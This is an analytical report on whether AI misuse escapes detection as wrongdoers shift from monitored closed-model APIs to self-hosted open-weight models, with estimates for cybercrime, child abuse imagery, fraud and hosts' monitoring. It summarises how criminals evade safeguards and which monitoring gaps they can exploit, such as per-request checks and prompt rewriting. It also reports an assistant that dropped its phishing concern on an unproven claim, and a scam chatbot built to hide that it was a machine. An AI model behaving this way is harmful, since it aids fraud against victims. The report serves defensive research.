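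The security company ThreatDown found that several AI services advertised to criminals repackaged mainstream models and ran on commercial clouds, according to SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor*. If such a service uses a closed model, the model's provider can still read the prompts, but all the criminals using the service may look like one customer.

Flashpoint, another security company, is the main dissenter. Its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* describes criminals who learned together on public forums how to use AI and then moved to private, local machines. Flashpoint concludes that they now produce malicious code and phishing campaigns mostly in closed environments, where defenders can't see them. This may be true, but it is hard to check. Forum discussion would also decline if AI tools had become so easy to use that nobody needed advice. Flashpoint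 also reports that criminals build tools to get around the safeguards on commercial models, so many of them evidently still want those models.

In the cases that outsiders can document, most cybercriminals who used AI in the first half of 2026 used closed models. Self-hosting was probably growing, but no one has measured how fast.

### Sexual images of children

Offenders who use AI to make sexual images of children appear to prefer self-hosted models. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts may legally view such images to get them removed. In *Harm without limits* (March 2026), the IWF reports that open-source models remain these offenders' "tool of choice". The models run on the offender's own computer, where no company checks the requests.

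Some forums on the dark web, the part of the internet that requires special software to reach, ban members who use cloud-based models. The members fear that a company would keep records and that the police could trace them. This is the clearest known case of provider monitoring driving wrongdoers away. The monitoring may have prevented some abuse by people who couldn't run a model themselves, but providers now see little of what these forums' members do.

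Price and capability do little to limit these offenders. They use image and video models, many of which run on consumer computers. They also adapt models and trade the adapted versions. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 such models on a single forum, some made to reproduce the likeness of known victims.

IWF is finding more AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Its analysts assessed 3,443 AI-generated videos as criminal in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the charity suggests that new open-source video models contributed to the rise because offenders adopted them immediately. It adds that its analysts have noticed a shift from images to video, but that it does not record it. IWF also found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse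 Images Surge 40%*. These totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, so they are a poor measure of how much of this material exists.

Hosted services are also misused. In January, IWF's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reported criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok Imagine, a closed tool from xAI. Analysts have also found websites that offer sexual conversations with simulated children and generate accompanying images. People reached some of these sites through social media advertisements. A company that runs such a site can read every request, but it is unlikely to report its own customers.

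The people who click on those advertisements are probably less careful than the members of a forum that bans cloud tools. The IWF's finding about the tool of choice may therefore describe committed offenders better than casual ones.

### Fraud and influence campaigns

Investigators can rarely tell from a scam letter or a political post which model wrote it. They can usually identify the model only if a provider recognizes its own user or the operator makes a mistake.

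Cisco Talos found two examples of such mistakes. A Russian-speaking fraudster used AI to help build a chatbot that tricked people out of cryptocurrency and was instructed never to reveal that it was a machine. Another operator used AI to build and run a bulk email system with tens of millions of records. The system sent fake policy updates to old addresses to find out which still worked. The assistant first warned him that this was close to phishing, but withdrew the objection when he claimed, without proof, that the recipients were former users of his site.

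In both cases, AI did the programming as well as the writing. Building a bulk email system takes a capable model and long sessions, while a small local model can write the messages. A fraudster could therefore build the system with a closed model and run it on an open-weight one. The closed model's provider would see the system being built, which looks much like ordinary software work, but none of the messages to victims. Transmit Security, which sells fraud prevention, expects criminals to use different models for different parts of an operation.

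Evidence on influence campaigns is more one-sided, because the best-known cases come from the providers' own threat reports. These reports show that some campaigns use closed models, but they would miss a campaign that generated its posts with a model running on a laptop. Fake news posts don't require a strong model, and better writing might not have helped the campaigns that Anthropic found, since most of them attracted little attention. Campaigns run on private machines could easily be common, but nobody has shown that they are.

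### Biology

Less is known about misuse in biology than in any other area. The cases described earlier came from Anthropic, which could see them because the scientists used Claude. The avian influenza researcher relied on Anthropic's weakest models, which suggests that at least some people will accept a weaker model to avoid being blocked. An open-weight model would offer the same trade-off.

Other sources of evidence are missing. A company whose data is stolen may find the intruder's tools, but a biological weapons project has no victims until someone uses the weapon. The project might need only a few hundred answers from a model, far too few to show up in any count of traffic. If the people involved used an open-weight model on a computer without an internet connection, no outsider would see anything. The lack of public cases involving self-hosted models is therefore no evidence either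 that such projects exist or that they are rare.

### 175,000 exposed servers

A wrongdoer can also avoid providers by using someone else's self-hosted model. For its report *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to look for servers running Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

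| What the scans found over 293 days | Number or share of servers |
|---|---|
| Seen at least once | 175,108, in 130 countries |
| Seen only once | 36% |
| Seen more than 100 times | 13%, or about 23,000 |
| Able to use tools, such as running code or calling other software | More than 48% |
| Able to interpret images | 22% |
| Running models that reason step by step | 26% |
| Carrying standard instructions to ignore safeguards | At least 201 |

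The headline number overstates the network's size at any one time because it counts every server seen on any of the 293 days. Home internet addresses also change, so the scans may have counted some machines more than once. The 23,000 persistent servers are a better guide, since they produced about 76% of the 7.23 million sightings. About 5,000 of the servers would be especially useful to an attacker because they were capable and could be reached 87% of the time.

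The most common model size was eight to 14 billion parameters, which suits an ordinary graphics card, and most models had been compressed to save memory. If each of the 23,000 persistent servers ran continuously at 16 tokens per second, they would produce about a trillion tokens a month. That is less than 0.01% of the total implied by Menlo Ventures' figures for US businesses, but it would be enough for about two billion scam letters of 500 tokens each.

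No provider monitors these servers, and whoever finds one can often use it without a password while the owner pays for the electricity. Investigators who trace the traffic would reach the owner first. Finding the owner may also be difficult, since SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the servers. About a third were on the largest clouds, where the cloud company can act on a complaint. Another third were on telecom and home networks, where there is often nobody who can act on one. China had about 30% of the servers and the US just over 20%, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*.

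However, the scans recorded only the models and abilities each server advertised, not users' prompts, so the researchers could not tell how many servers criminals used or whether any crime resulted. Even the 201 servers with instructions to ignore safeguards are weak evidence of bad intent, because people also remove safeguards to write fiction or test security. There may be more than 201 such servers, since the researchers could see only instructions that a server disclosed.

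The study also gives a poor estimate of how much self-hosting there is, because it covered only one program and missed every properly protected machine, including those of careful criminals.

There is separate evidence that criminals exploit this kind of access. SecurityWeek mentions a case, documented by the company Pillar Security, in which someone hijacked more than 30 language models and made money from them. One case confirms that a market exists, but it could still be a small one.

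### Why known cases overrepresent closed models

Providers can find misuse only on their own services, so misuse elsewhere is undercounted. Reports that reuse providers' data have the same gap. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic employees (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), analyzes a year of the company's investigations, and some of its results went into Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Those results describe attackers who used Claude and whom Anthropic noticed, but a reader of Verizon's report could easily think they describe all attackers who use AI.

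Evidence from outside the providers has a similar bias. Cisco Talos worked from files left behind by tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which mostly connect to closed models. Unlike a provider's sample, Talos's can include people the provider never caught. But Talos found these hackers because they were careless, and researchers found the hacker with the CV for the same reason.

Check Point Research likewise would not have learned how VoidLink, an advanced piece of malware, was made if its developer had not left planning documents exposed. He had used a commercial AI tool to write more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week, and the malware had at first looked like the work of a whole team. Check Point warns that skilled criminals leave few traces on forums and that the extent of their AI use is "almost certainly underestimated". These criminals are also the most able to run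 a large model themselves.

A simple correction shows how much this could matter:

> True ratio of closed to self-hosted cases = known ratio ÷ how many times likelier a closed-model case is to become known

Suppose investigators know of 20 break-ins that used closed models and two that used self-hosted ones, a ratio of ten to one. If closed-model cases are twice as likely to become known, the true ratio is five closed-model cases to one self-hosted case. If they are ten times as likely, the two kinds are equally common, and if they are 30 times as likely, there are three self-hosted cases for every closed-model one. Nobody has measured this difference, so the known cases are compatible with all three ratios.

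The opposite bias can also occur. IWF's analysts spend time on forums whose members reject cloud tools, so they may see more self-hosting and less use of hosted apps than is typical.

The best remedy is to select cases by something other than the model used. When police seize a suspect's computer, they could record whether it holds downloaded models, logs from a closed model, or both. A few hundred such examinations for each type of crime would give a better estimate than any number of providers' reports, although they would still miss people the police never catch.

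## Estimating how much detection is lost

How much misuse gets detected depends on where it takes place, how much of the traffic there someone monitors, and how often the monitoring works. Multiplying these three numbers for each arrangement and adding up the results gives an overall estimate:

> Share of misuse detected = sum, over all arrangements, of (share of misuse there × share of that traffic monitored × chance of catching monitored misuse)

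The first number is a share of misuse, so the forecasts of where US businesses will run their models, which predict shares of use, can't substitute for it.

### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Arrangement | Share of misuse | Traffic monitored | Monitored misuse caught | Detected, as a share of all misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | 70% | 100% | 50% | 35% |
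| Hosts | 20% | 30% | 30% | 1.8% |
| Self-hosting | 10% | None | None | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 36.8% |

If only honest customers leave the providers, none of these numbers changes, and detection stays at about 37%. Detection falls if misuse moves too. For example, if the providers' share of misuse drops to 50%, and hosts and self-hosting account for 25% each, total detection falls to about 27%.

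Using shares of use in the formula would be misleading, because the result would appear to show a large loss of detection even if no wrongdoer had switched models. The formula gives 38% with today's estimated shares of business tokens and 23% with the high forecast for the end of 2027.

The same shift in misuse would lower detection by less than two percentage points if providers caught 10% of the misuse on their services, and by almost 18 if they caught 90%. If hosts monitored all their traffic and caught half the misuse in it, total detection after the shift would be 37.5%, slightly more than in the original example.

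Running the formula separately for each kind of harm is better, because an average across all harms would hide a low detection rate for one of them. For example, offenders who make sexual images of children seem to prefer self-hosting, so their shares might be 10% on providers' services, 10% on hosts' services and 80% self-hosted. With the same catch rates, only about 6% of that misuse would be detected.

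### Partial monitoring and mixed operations

A provider may monitor traffic for some kinds of misuse and not others. As of August 2026, for instance, OpenAI's checks for customers with zero data retention looked at each interaction individually, which makes them weak against misuse spread over many requests. Suppose 30% of the misuse on providers' services comes from accounts without stored history, and providers catch 20% of that misuse instead of 50%. Overall detection then falls from about 37% to 30.5%, even though nobody has moved to self-hosting.

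Some operations also use several models. According to Axios's *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), the groups OpenAI discovered typically planned with ChatGPT and then carried out the plan with other models. One group used ChatGPT to work on automated phishing that it wanted to run on DeepSeek's model.

It makes sense to count such an operation once, as detected if anyone caught any part of it. If the operation uses two providers, each with an independent 50% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one does is 75%. If it uses one such provider and a self-hosted model, the chance is at most 50%, and lower if the wrongdoer sends the incriminating requests to the self-hosted model.

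### Fewer honest accounts, fewer false alarms

Investigators' work can become easier when honest customers leave. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to abusers. Its software flags half the abusers and 0.1% of the honest accounts, which makes 500 correct flags and 999 false ones, so about a third of the flags are correct. If half the honest customers leave, the false flags fall to about 500, and about half of all flags are correct.

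*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts Stefan Axelsson's argument, from a 2000 paper on network intrusion detection, that a detector needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high catch rate. In the example above, raising the catch rate from 50% to 60% adds 100 correct flags, while raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 999 false ones. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of how to set detection thresholds, gives a similar example with email, in which a false-alarm rate of 1% sends 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts and a rate of 1.5% sends 750.

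Published error rates may count requests or test sessions instead of accounts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports a system that refused 0.05% of real traffic. That is half the invented rate of 0.1%, but it is a share of traffic, not of customers. If each request had a 0.05% chance of refusal, an honest customer who sent 1,000 requests would have about a 39% chance of being refused at least once. A provider that investigated every account with a refusal would mostly investigate honest customers.

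Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a monitor that reads a model's internal activations as it works. With false alarms allowed in up to 5% of harmless sessions, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the Kimi K3 model to read the text. At those rates, the activation monitor would correctly flag 931 of the million accounts and wrongly flag about 50,000, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. The harmless sessions in the test were deliberately difficult, so ordinary customers should trigger far fewer false alarms.

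When investigators have fewer false alarms to check, they can look harder for abusers. In the example, they had 1,499 flags to review before the honest customers left and about 1,000 afterwards. With the same staff, they could switch to a more sensitive setting that catches 600 abusers and flags 0.18% of the remaining honest accounts. Providers' catch rate would rise to 60%, and overall detection would rise from about 37% to 44%.

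How much false alarms fall when customers leave the API depends on which customers leave. A security firm that studies malware probably causes many false alarms, while an insurer that sorts scanned claims causes almost none. The insurer has the better financial reason to self-host because its workload is steady, so customers who leave to save money may do little to reduce false alarms.

Successful appeals give a rough idea of how often providers ban accounts by mistake. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals for the second half of 2025. The successful appeals equal about 0.1% of the bans, but this is a minimum, since many people banned by mistake may never have appealed. The bans also cover every kind of rule-breaking, including use from unsupported countries, so most may have nothing to do with serious misuse.

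### What honest customers take with them

When an honest company switches to self-hosting, any employees who misuse AI may move their misuse to the company's machines too. If such employees account for 10 of the 70 percentage points of misuse on providers' services, and half of their employers switch, detection falls from 36.8% to 34.3%, unless the employers catch some of the misuse themselves.

The effect on key theft is less clear. A company with no provider account has no key to steal, but thieves can look in many other places. Anthropic reports that one ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The larger loss may be the warning that a provider can give its customers. A provider that sees unusual activity on a customer's key can tell the customer that someone has broken in, but no provider is monitoring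 a self-hosted model when an intruder takes it over.

When customers leave, the provider also loses revenue. If it spends a fixed fraction of revenue on investigators, losing half its revenue leaves it with half as many investigators for the same number of abusers. This is a distant concern, because closed models' total traffic is still growing fast even as their share falls.

The public may learn less about new methods too. When Anthropic published details of an influence operation it had disrupted, OpenAI linked it to an actor whose operation OpenAI had shut down the previous year. Developers of open-weight models can also learn from the abuse of comparable closed models, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests they study as an indirect signal.

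If the customers who switch to self-hosting are all honest, providers will mainly learn less about misuse inside companies, such as what thieves do with stolen keys. The loss would be much greater if abusers switched, because misuse seen on closed models would no longer be a good indication of misuse on open-weight ones.

### Deterrence and displacement

The formula counts only misuse that takes place. Strict monitoring may deter some people from trying and push others to unmonitored models. Criminologists call this second effect displacement. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases of misuse, divided as in the worked example, stricter checks drive 200 away from providers.

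| What happens to the 200 cases | Total misuse | Detected | Share detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stay with providers | 1,000 | 368 | 36.8% | 632 |
| All move to self-hosting | 1,000 | 268 | 26.8% | 732 |
| Half move and half never happen | 900 | 268 | 29.8% | 632 |
| None of them happens | 800 | 268 | 33.5% | 532 |

The share of misuse detected falls even when all 200 people give up, which is the best outcome for everyone else. The amount of undetected misuse is therefore a better measure of whether strict monitoring is worthwhile. In this example, monitoring reduces undetected misuse if more than half of the people it drives away give up. The table leaves out any increase in the detection rate among those who stay.

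*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of thousands of discussions on cybercrime forums, provides the best evidence on how criminals respond. After late 2024, forum users found it increasingly hard to get past the safeguards on the main chatbots, and workarounds usually lasted no more than a week. Some turned to offline open-weight models, but these were slower, needed a lot of computing power and gave much worse results. The study concludes that safeguards, though fairly easy to evade, add enough trouble and expense to hold back large-scale use by beginners.

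Many forum users stayed with closed models and looked for ways around the rules. They traded accounts and asked for help evading bans, and from January 2026 they adopted Claude widely, mostly for ordinary programming. This suggests that many wrongdoers would rather evade a provider's controls than run their own model. But the evidence is more about refusals than monitoring, and the most skilled criminals may not discuss their methods on forums. Some forums for child abuse images have clearly done the opposite and banned cloud tools.

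Research on other crimes gives some reason to doubt that displacement cancels out the benefits of prevention. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations, and in 27% a drop in crime that spread beyond the places or people the measure was meant to protect.

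CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a later review, found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it. Most were about crime moving to another place, and only a few found criminals changing their methods, which is closer to switching models. Downloading a model may also be much easier than finding a new neighbourhood to burgle, so these results are at best a rough guide.

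A closer comparison is the police campaign against websites that let customers pay to knock other sites offline with a flood of traffic. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied two rounds of seizures. Police seized 49 web addresses in December 2022, and more than half of the sites returned, after a median of one day. But the returning sites drew 80–90% fewer visitors, and attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%. The effect lasted about six weeks at most, and a second round in May 2023 had little effect on attacks.

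Warnings worked for longer in an earlier British campaign that Vu and colleagues describe. For about six months, police paid for search advertisements telling people searching for such services that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. If AI users respond similarly, a burst of bans will achieve less than steady monitoring that people know about.

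Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose estimating deterrence in hours. Testers try to get harmful answers from a model and record how long it takes. They keep their accounts throughout, but each time the provider would have banned them, the developer adds the time needed to open a new account. A separate team measures that time. The developer then compares the total with how long novices would be willing to keep trying.

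Suppose a wrongdoer would face ten bans and each would take five hours to get around, for a total of 50 hours. If he were willing to spend only 40, he would abandon that provider. But if he could set up a good enough open-weight model in 20 hours, he would probably do that instead of giving up. The time needed to self-host therefore largely determines whether strict monitoring deters misuse or moves it to self-hosted models.

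### The least certain inputs

The most uncertain input is the share of misuse that already takes place on self-hosted models. If that share is 50% instead of the invented 10%, and the rest is divided between providers and hosts as before, only about 20% of misuse is detected.

Tracing harmful material back to a model would help, but according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), people who share AI-generated images rarely disclose how they made them. Watermarks could identify some models, though it is still unclear which would survive attempts to remove them. Checking for models on computers that police seize is more promising because it doesn't depend on recognizing a model's output.

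Providers' catch rate is almost as uncertain and affects the result just as much. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found no public evaluations of the monitoring systems that companies such as Anthropic use internally. Providers could estimate their catch rate by planting test accounts, checking known attacks, or comparing their lists of bans. For example, if Anthropic identified wrongdoers who also had OpenAI accounts, the share OpenAI had already banned would roughly estimate OpenAI's catch rate for people who use both services. The comparison must exclude bans that followed a tip from the other company, and it would miss anyone who evaded both.

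A single measurement would soon be out of date. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned cyber accounts posing at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of their study year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge better detection may explain part of the increase. Repeating the same planted-account test every few months would help separate improvements in monitoring from changes in misuse.

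Hosts already know what share of their traffic is monitored and could publish it, so this should be the easiest input to establish. Test accounts could then measure how much misuse the hosts catch.

Deterrence is harder to measure because it leaves no cases to count. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* suggests tracking the prices of services that make images the main models refuse to produce. In 2023, one forum seller charged $1 for a fake nude picture. A rising price could mean safeguards are making such images harder to produce, but better open-weight models would push the price down even if the safeguards on closed models were working well. A provider could get clearer evidence by introducing a new identity check in one country first and comparing reported misuse there and elsewhere, including misuse of other companies' models.

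## Who else could detect misuse

When a provider can't monitor misuse, hosts, cloud companies, employers, victims, banks and suppliers may still notice it, which limits the drop in detection. If providers catch 50% of one kind of fraud and banks independently catch 60%, together they catch 80%. If every fraudster then switches to a self-hosted model, the banks still catch 60%, so detection falls by 20 percentage points, compared with 50 if only providers had been catching the fraud. For a harm that others catch only 10% of the time, detection would fall by 45 points.

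### What hosts may check

A host runs the model, so it can read prompts, block answers and close accounts as a provider can. The table compares what six services publish about this. Its sources are documents from AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Together AI, along with Fireworks AI's *Zero Data Retention* and Meta's *Llama API Data Commitments*.

| Service | Prompts it may store | Checks it describes |
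|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Traffic to named closed models, but not to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models | Automated detection; scans of images for child sexual abuse material |
| Google Cloud | All traffic to named closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI; for most of Google's own models, only prompts that look suspicious | Classifiers, then Google staff |
| Microsoft | Samples of suspicious traffic to models it designates "Azure Direct" | Real-time filters, review by AI models, then staff if necessary |
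| Fireworks AI | None for open-weight models, unless the customer agrees | None |
| Together AI | Depends on the customer's settings | None in detail, but it may share data to investigate wrongdoing |
| Meta's Llama API | Not stated | Use of prompts and answers to enforce its rules |

These documents set out what each company may do. A company's actual checks could be stricter or laxer, and planting test accounts would be the best way to find out.

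The strictest rules cover closed models, largely because their developers insist on them. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company that resells closed models, applies Anthropic's 30-day storage rule to the Fable models but offers OpenAI's models with zero data retention. Anthropic can demand storage because it can stop supplying the model. A developer that has published its weights can't cut off a host in this way. It can attach a use policy to its licence, but Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that such policies apply to users' behaviour, not the model's. Enforcing them requires someone who can see what users do.

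Large customers can often avoid the closest checks. Google Cloud exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from prompt logging for most of Google's own models. Microsoft lets approved customers switch off human review but warns that detection may then be less accurate. If automated checks still find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the account or ask the customer to turn human review back on.

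By default, Fireworks AI keeps no history of requests, so it can't search past requests for misuse spread over many of them. It could still run a classifier on a request while it is in memory, though its policy doesn't mention one. One of its interfaces does store conversations for 30 days unless the customer opts out. If a Together AI customer turns storage off, investigators can't retrieve anything later. Together AI also promises to tell customers promptly when the police ask for their data, unless the law forbids it.

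OpenRouter forwards requests to other companies, which it sorts by their rules for storing data. One tier, "Safety Retention", covers companies that may keep any request, but only to prevent abuse. Users can exclude companies whose rules they dislike, which can help a bank protect its clients but can also help a fraudster find companies that keep nothing.

A host could also keep a less revealing record than the full text. For a version of Gemini 4 with looser cybersecurity limits, Google Cloud may turn prompts into anonymized "shingles", though it also logs the prompts themselves. Shingles are short, overlapping strings of words, which software can convert into codes. A 100-word prompt contains 96 overlapping five-word strings. Changing one word alters at most five of them, so two near-copies share about 95% of their codes. An attacker who sent hundreds of slight variations would therefore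 be noticeable even if the host kept only the codes. The comparison would miss an attacker who had another model completely rewrite each prompt.

### Thin margins and promises of privacy

Automated checks are affordable even for a cheap host. Take one that processes a trillion tokens of gpt-oss-120b a day at the lowest price found earlier, about 4.3 cents per million. With 9,000 tokens per request, it earns about $43,000 from 111 million requests. These are rough costs for three stages of checking, with invented rates:

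- A small classifier that costs 0.1 cents per million tokens reads everything, for $1,000 a day.
- It flags 0.05% of requests, or about 56,000. A stronger model rereads them at $0.70 per million tokens, for about $350.
- The stronger model passes on 1% of those, or about 560, to staff who cost $1 per review.

The total is about $1,900 a day, or 4% of revenue. Without the middle stage, staff would have to review all 56,000 flagged requests, which would cost more than the host earns. Thin margins therefore make human review difficult but don't explain a lack of automated checks. Even so, spending $1,900 a day would take about 40% of the profit of a host with a 10% margin.

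Hosts' promises of privacy are probably a bigger obstacle to checking for misuse. Some customers choose open-weight models to keep control of their data, and hosts compete for them by advertising that they store none of it. A customer who dislikes a host's checks can easily switch to another. The host pays for the checks, but they mostly benefit strangers who would otherwise become victims. If a country required all its hosts to check, none would be at a disadvantage to domestic competitors for doing so, but customers could still buy from hosts abroad.

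### What a cloud company can infer from outside

A company that rents out machines usually can't read what runs on them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that it could still help regulators in four ways: by securing its machines, keeping records, verifying what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules. They list what such companies know:

| Information | Does the cloud company have it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
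|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Type of machine and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, at a cost in performance |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some companies do | Partly, at a cost in performance |
| Code, prompts and answers | Normally not | – |

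These data can reveal what a customer is doing. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, and its machines exchange data with each other in regular patterns but send little to the internet. A model serving the public exchanges data with the internet all day, and its load rises and falls with its users' activity. In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues cite, software distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and a real cloud is more varied. Even at 95% accuracy, a company with 10,000 customers would mislabel 500 of them.

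The larger problem is that labelling a workload correctly does little to reveal misuse. A chip that writes scam letters uses about as much power and sends about as much data as one that sorts insurance claims. Heim and colleagues designed their scheme for the training of the most powerful models, where scale itself is the warning sign. They estimate that a training run large enough to trigger the former US reporting rule would need about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days. An extortion gang could run GLM-5.2 on eight B200s, and a fraudster needs one chip at most, so neither would stand out among ordinary customers.

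Other signals would require either access to the model or technology that isn't ready. Many large models send each token through only a few of their specialized parts, called experts. Ansari describes using records of which experts were active to tell programming from other work. The software that runs the model produces those records, so a cloud company outside the machine can't normally see them. Ansari found no service that monitored use by measuring the energy each request consumed.

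Confidential computing encrypts memory, which would make the content still harder to reach. The cloud company could not then produce the prompts even under a court order, although bills, power use and network traffic would remain visible. The same technology could also support oversight, because remote attestation could let an operator show that it uses a particular model with its misuse filter switched on, without revealing any prompts. Ansari expects this to be practical for AI services within two to three years. It would help with operators who volunteer or are legally required to take part, but not with criminals, who would rent ordinary machines instead.

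### Identity checks and the present rules

Knowing who rents a machine helps most after harm has occurred. If investigators trace an attack to an address in a data centre, a verified name gives them a first lead. The cloud company can also close the account and refuse to open another for the same person.

Banks already make such checks, and for risky customers they may commission a report on who really owns a company. Commissioning a report is practical for the few firms that rent tens of thousands of chips, but not for everyone who rents a single chip. Cheap checks rely on documents that people can forge, and Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that websites were already offering AI-generated photographs of fake identity cards. Identity checks also fail when a hacker takes over a customer's server. The hacker who broke into 14 companies did this, so a check would have led to the server's owner.

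US rules concentrate on foreign customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, compared this to the checks other industries use against fraud and terrorist financing. In March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as not enacted.

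Since then, attention has moved to China's use of rented chips:

- In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), BIS did not then treat cloud services as exports.
- In June, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, as *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports.
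- In November, BIS issued an interim final rule to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by using the chips remotely, according to Haslam (2026), in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. It requires licences for certain cloud operations, Radar Digital's *US restricts remote access to AI chips and data centers* (2026) adds.

These measures mainly concern who may use powerful chips, not what people do with an open-weight model. They aren't designed to catch an American fraudster who rents one chip in Ohio. When reporting is voluntary, a cloud company also has little reason to report a paying customer.

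The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari points out that the Act has no similar threshold for inference. EU rules also make data centres of 500 kilowatts or more report their energy use, which indicates their size but doesn't provide information about their tenants. A requirement to collect more information about customers would have to comply with EU privacy law.

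### Employers watching their own staff and agents

An organization that runs its own model can see every prompt and knows its staff better than any provider could. A working arrangement needs these parts:

- One gateway that handles every request, so that nobody can reach the model directly.
- A separate log-in for each person and each AI agent, in place of shared keys.
- Logs that record agents' actions as well as text, kept where the model's administrators can't alter them.
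- Classifiers that check prompts and answers, and software that compares each user's requests over time.
- Limits on which tools an agent may use, and a way to stop it at once.
- A named person who reads the alerts, and a rule on when to tell the police or other victims.

AWS recommends some of this to customers building their own AI applications, including filters on prompts and continuous monitoring for changes in how people use an application.

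Storing the logs costs very little. If 1,000 employees each send 30 requests a day of 1,000 tokens, they produce about 120 megabytes of text a day. If software flags 0.1% of the requests, someone has to review 30 a day, which takes two and a half hours at five minutes each. A company with a security team can manage that, but a firm of 20 people may have nobody who knows how to handle an alert, even though it would get less than one a day.

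An agent like the one that attacked Hugging Face can take thousands of actions, too many for a person to read as they happen. Checking each action against written rules before it takes effect is more practical. For example, a rule could block connections to any machine that isn't on a list. Commercial services already offer such controls, according to Ansari, but an operator that self-hosts has to set them up and maintain them.

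Employees may object to the company reading questions they would not want a manager to see, and a full record of prompts is worth stealing. Deleting prompts sooner and letting reviewers see only flagged text would reduce both problems, but would make misuse that unfolds slowly harder to find.

The arrangement works only if the operator wants to find misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that anyone with access to an open-weight model can easily disable the filters around it. A fraudster who runs his own model will do so, and a company whose business is illegal surveillance has no reason to report itself. Even an honest company may quietly dismiss an employee who misused the model to avoid embarrassment, which leaves the employee's victims elsewhere unaware.

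### Victims, banks, platforms and sellers of DNA

People who misuse a model usually have to act outside it to cause harm, and others can notice those actions without knowing which model was involved. They can therefore detect misuse just as well when the model is self-hosted, but usually later than an API provider would.

An attacked company can see the break-in on its own network. The intruder in the earlier example, who made five ordinary-looking requests to an AI model, would leave much clearer signs there: a scan of the company's servers, errors on its log-in page, a burst of password attempts and the export of a whole customer table. The company can also plant a false password that no employee has any reason to use. This trap costs little and produces few false alarms, because anyone who tries the password is almost certainly an intruder.

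Victims sometimes recognize an attack before the provider does, as Hugging Face apparently did. But a small company may notice a fast intruder too late, and a careful spy may copy documents slowly enough to look like an employee. Few people object to a company guarding its own network, so the main obstacle is the cost of staff.

Banks are well placed to detect fraud because they can see where the money goes. If ten strangers each send $2,000 to the same new account in a week, each victim's bank sees one payment that its customer approved, but the receiving bank sees all ten and can hold the transfers and ask questions. Fraudsters respond by spreading payments over many accounts or asking for cryptocurrency. Stricter checks also freeze honest people's money.

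Social media companies can detect an influence campaign by checking when its accounts were created, which devices they share and whether they post together. AI can easily word every post differently, so these signs are more useful than matching text. Platforms see much less of private groups and of campaigns that run their own websites. Their decisions are also open to dispute, because real supporters of a cause sometimes coordinate too.

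Platforms and hosts can detect known sexual images of children by comparing uploads with codes made from images that analysts have already identified. A newly generated image has no match, so a classifier or a person has to recognize it. AWS may block an image that its software flags, examine it and report it to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children. Such checks miss images that an offender makes at home and trades through encrypted channels. To find those, the police depend on infiltrating forums, following payments and examining seized computers.

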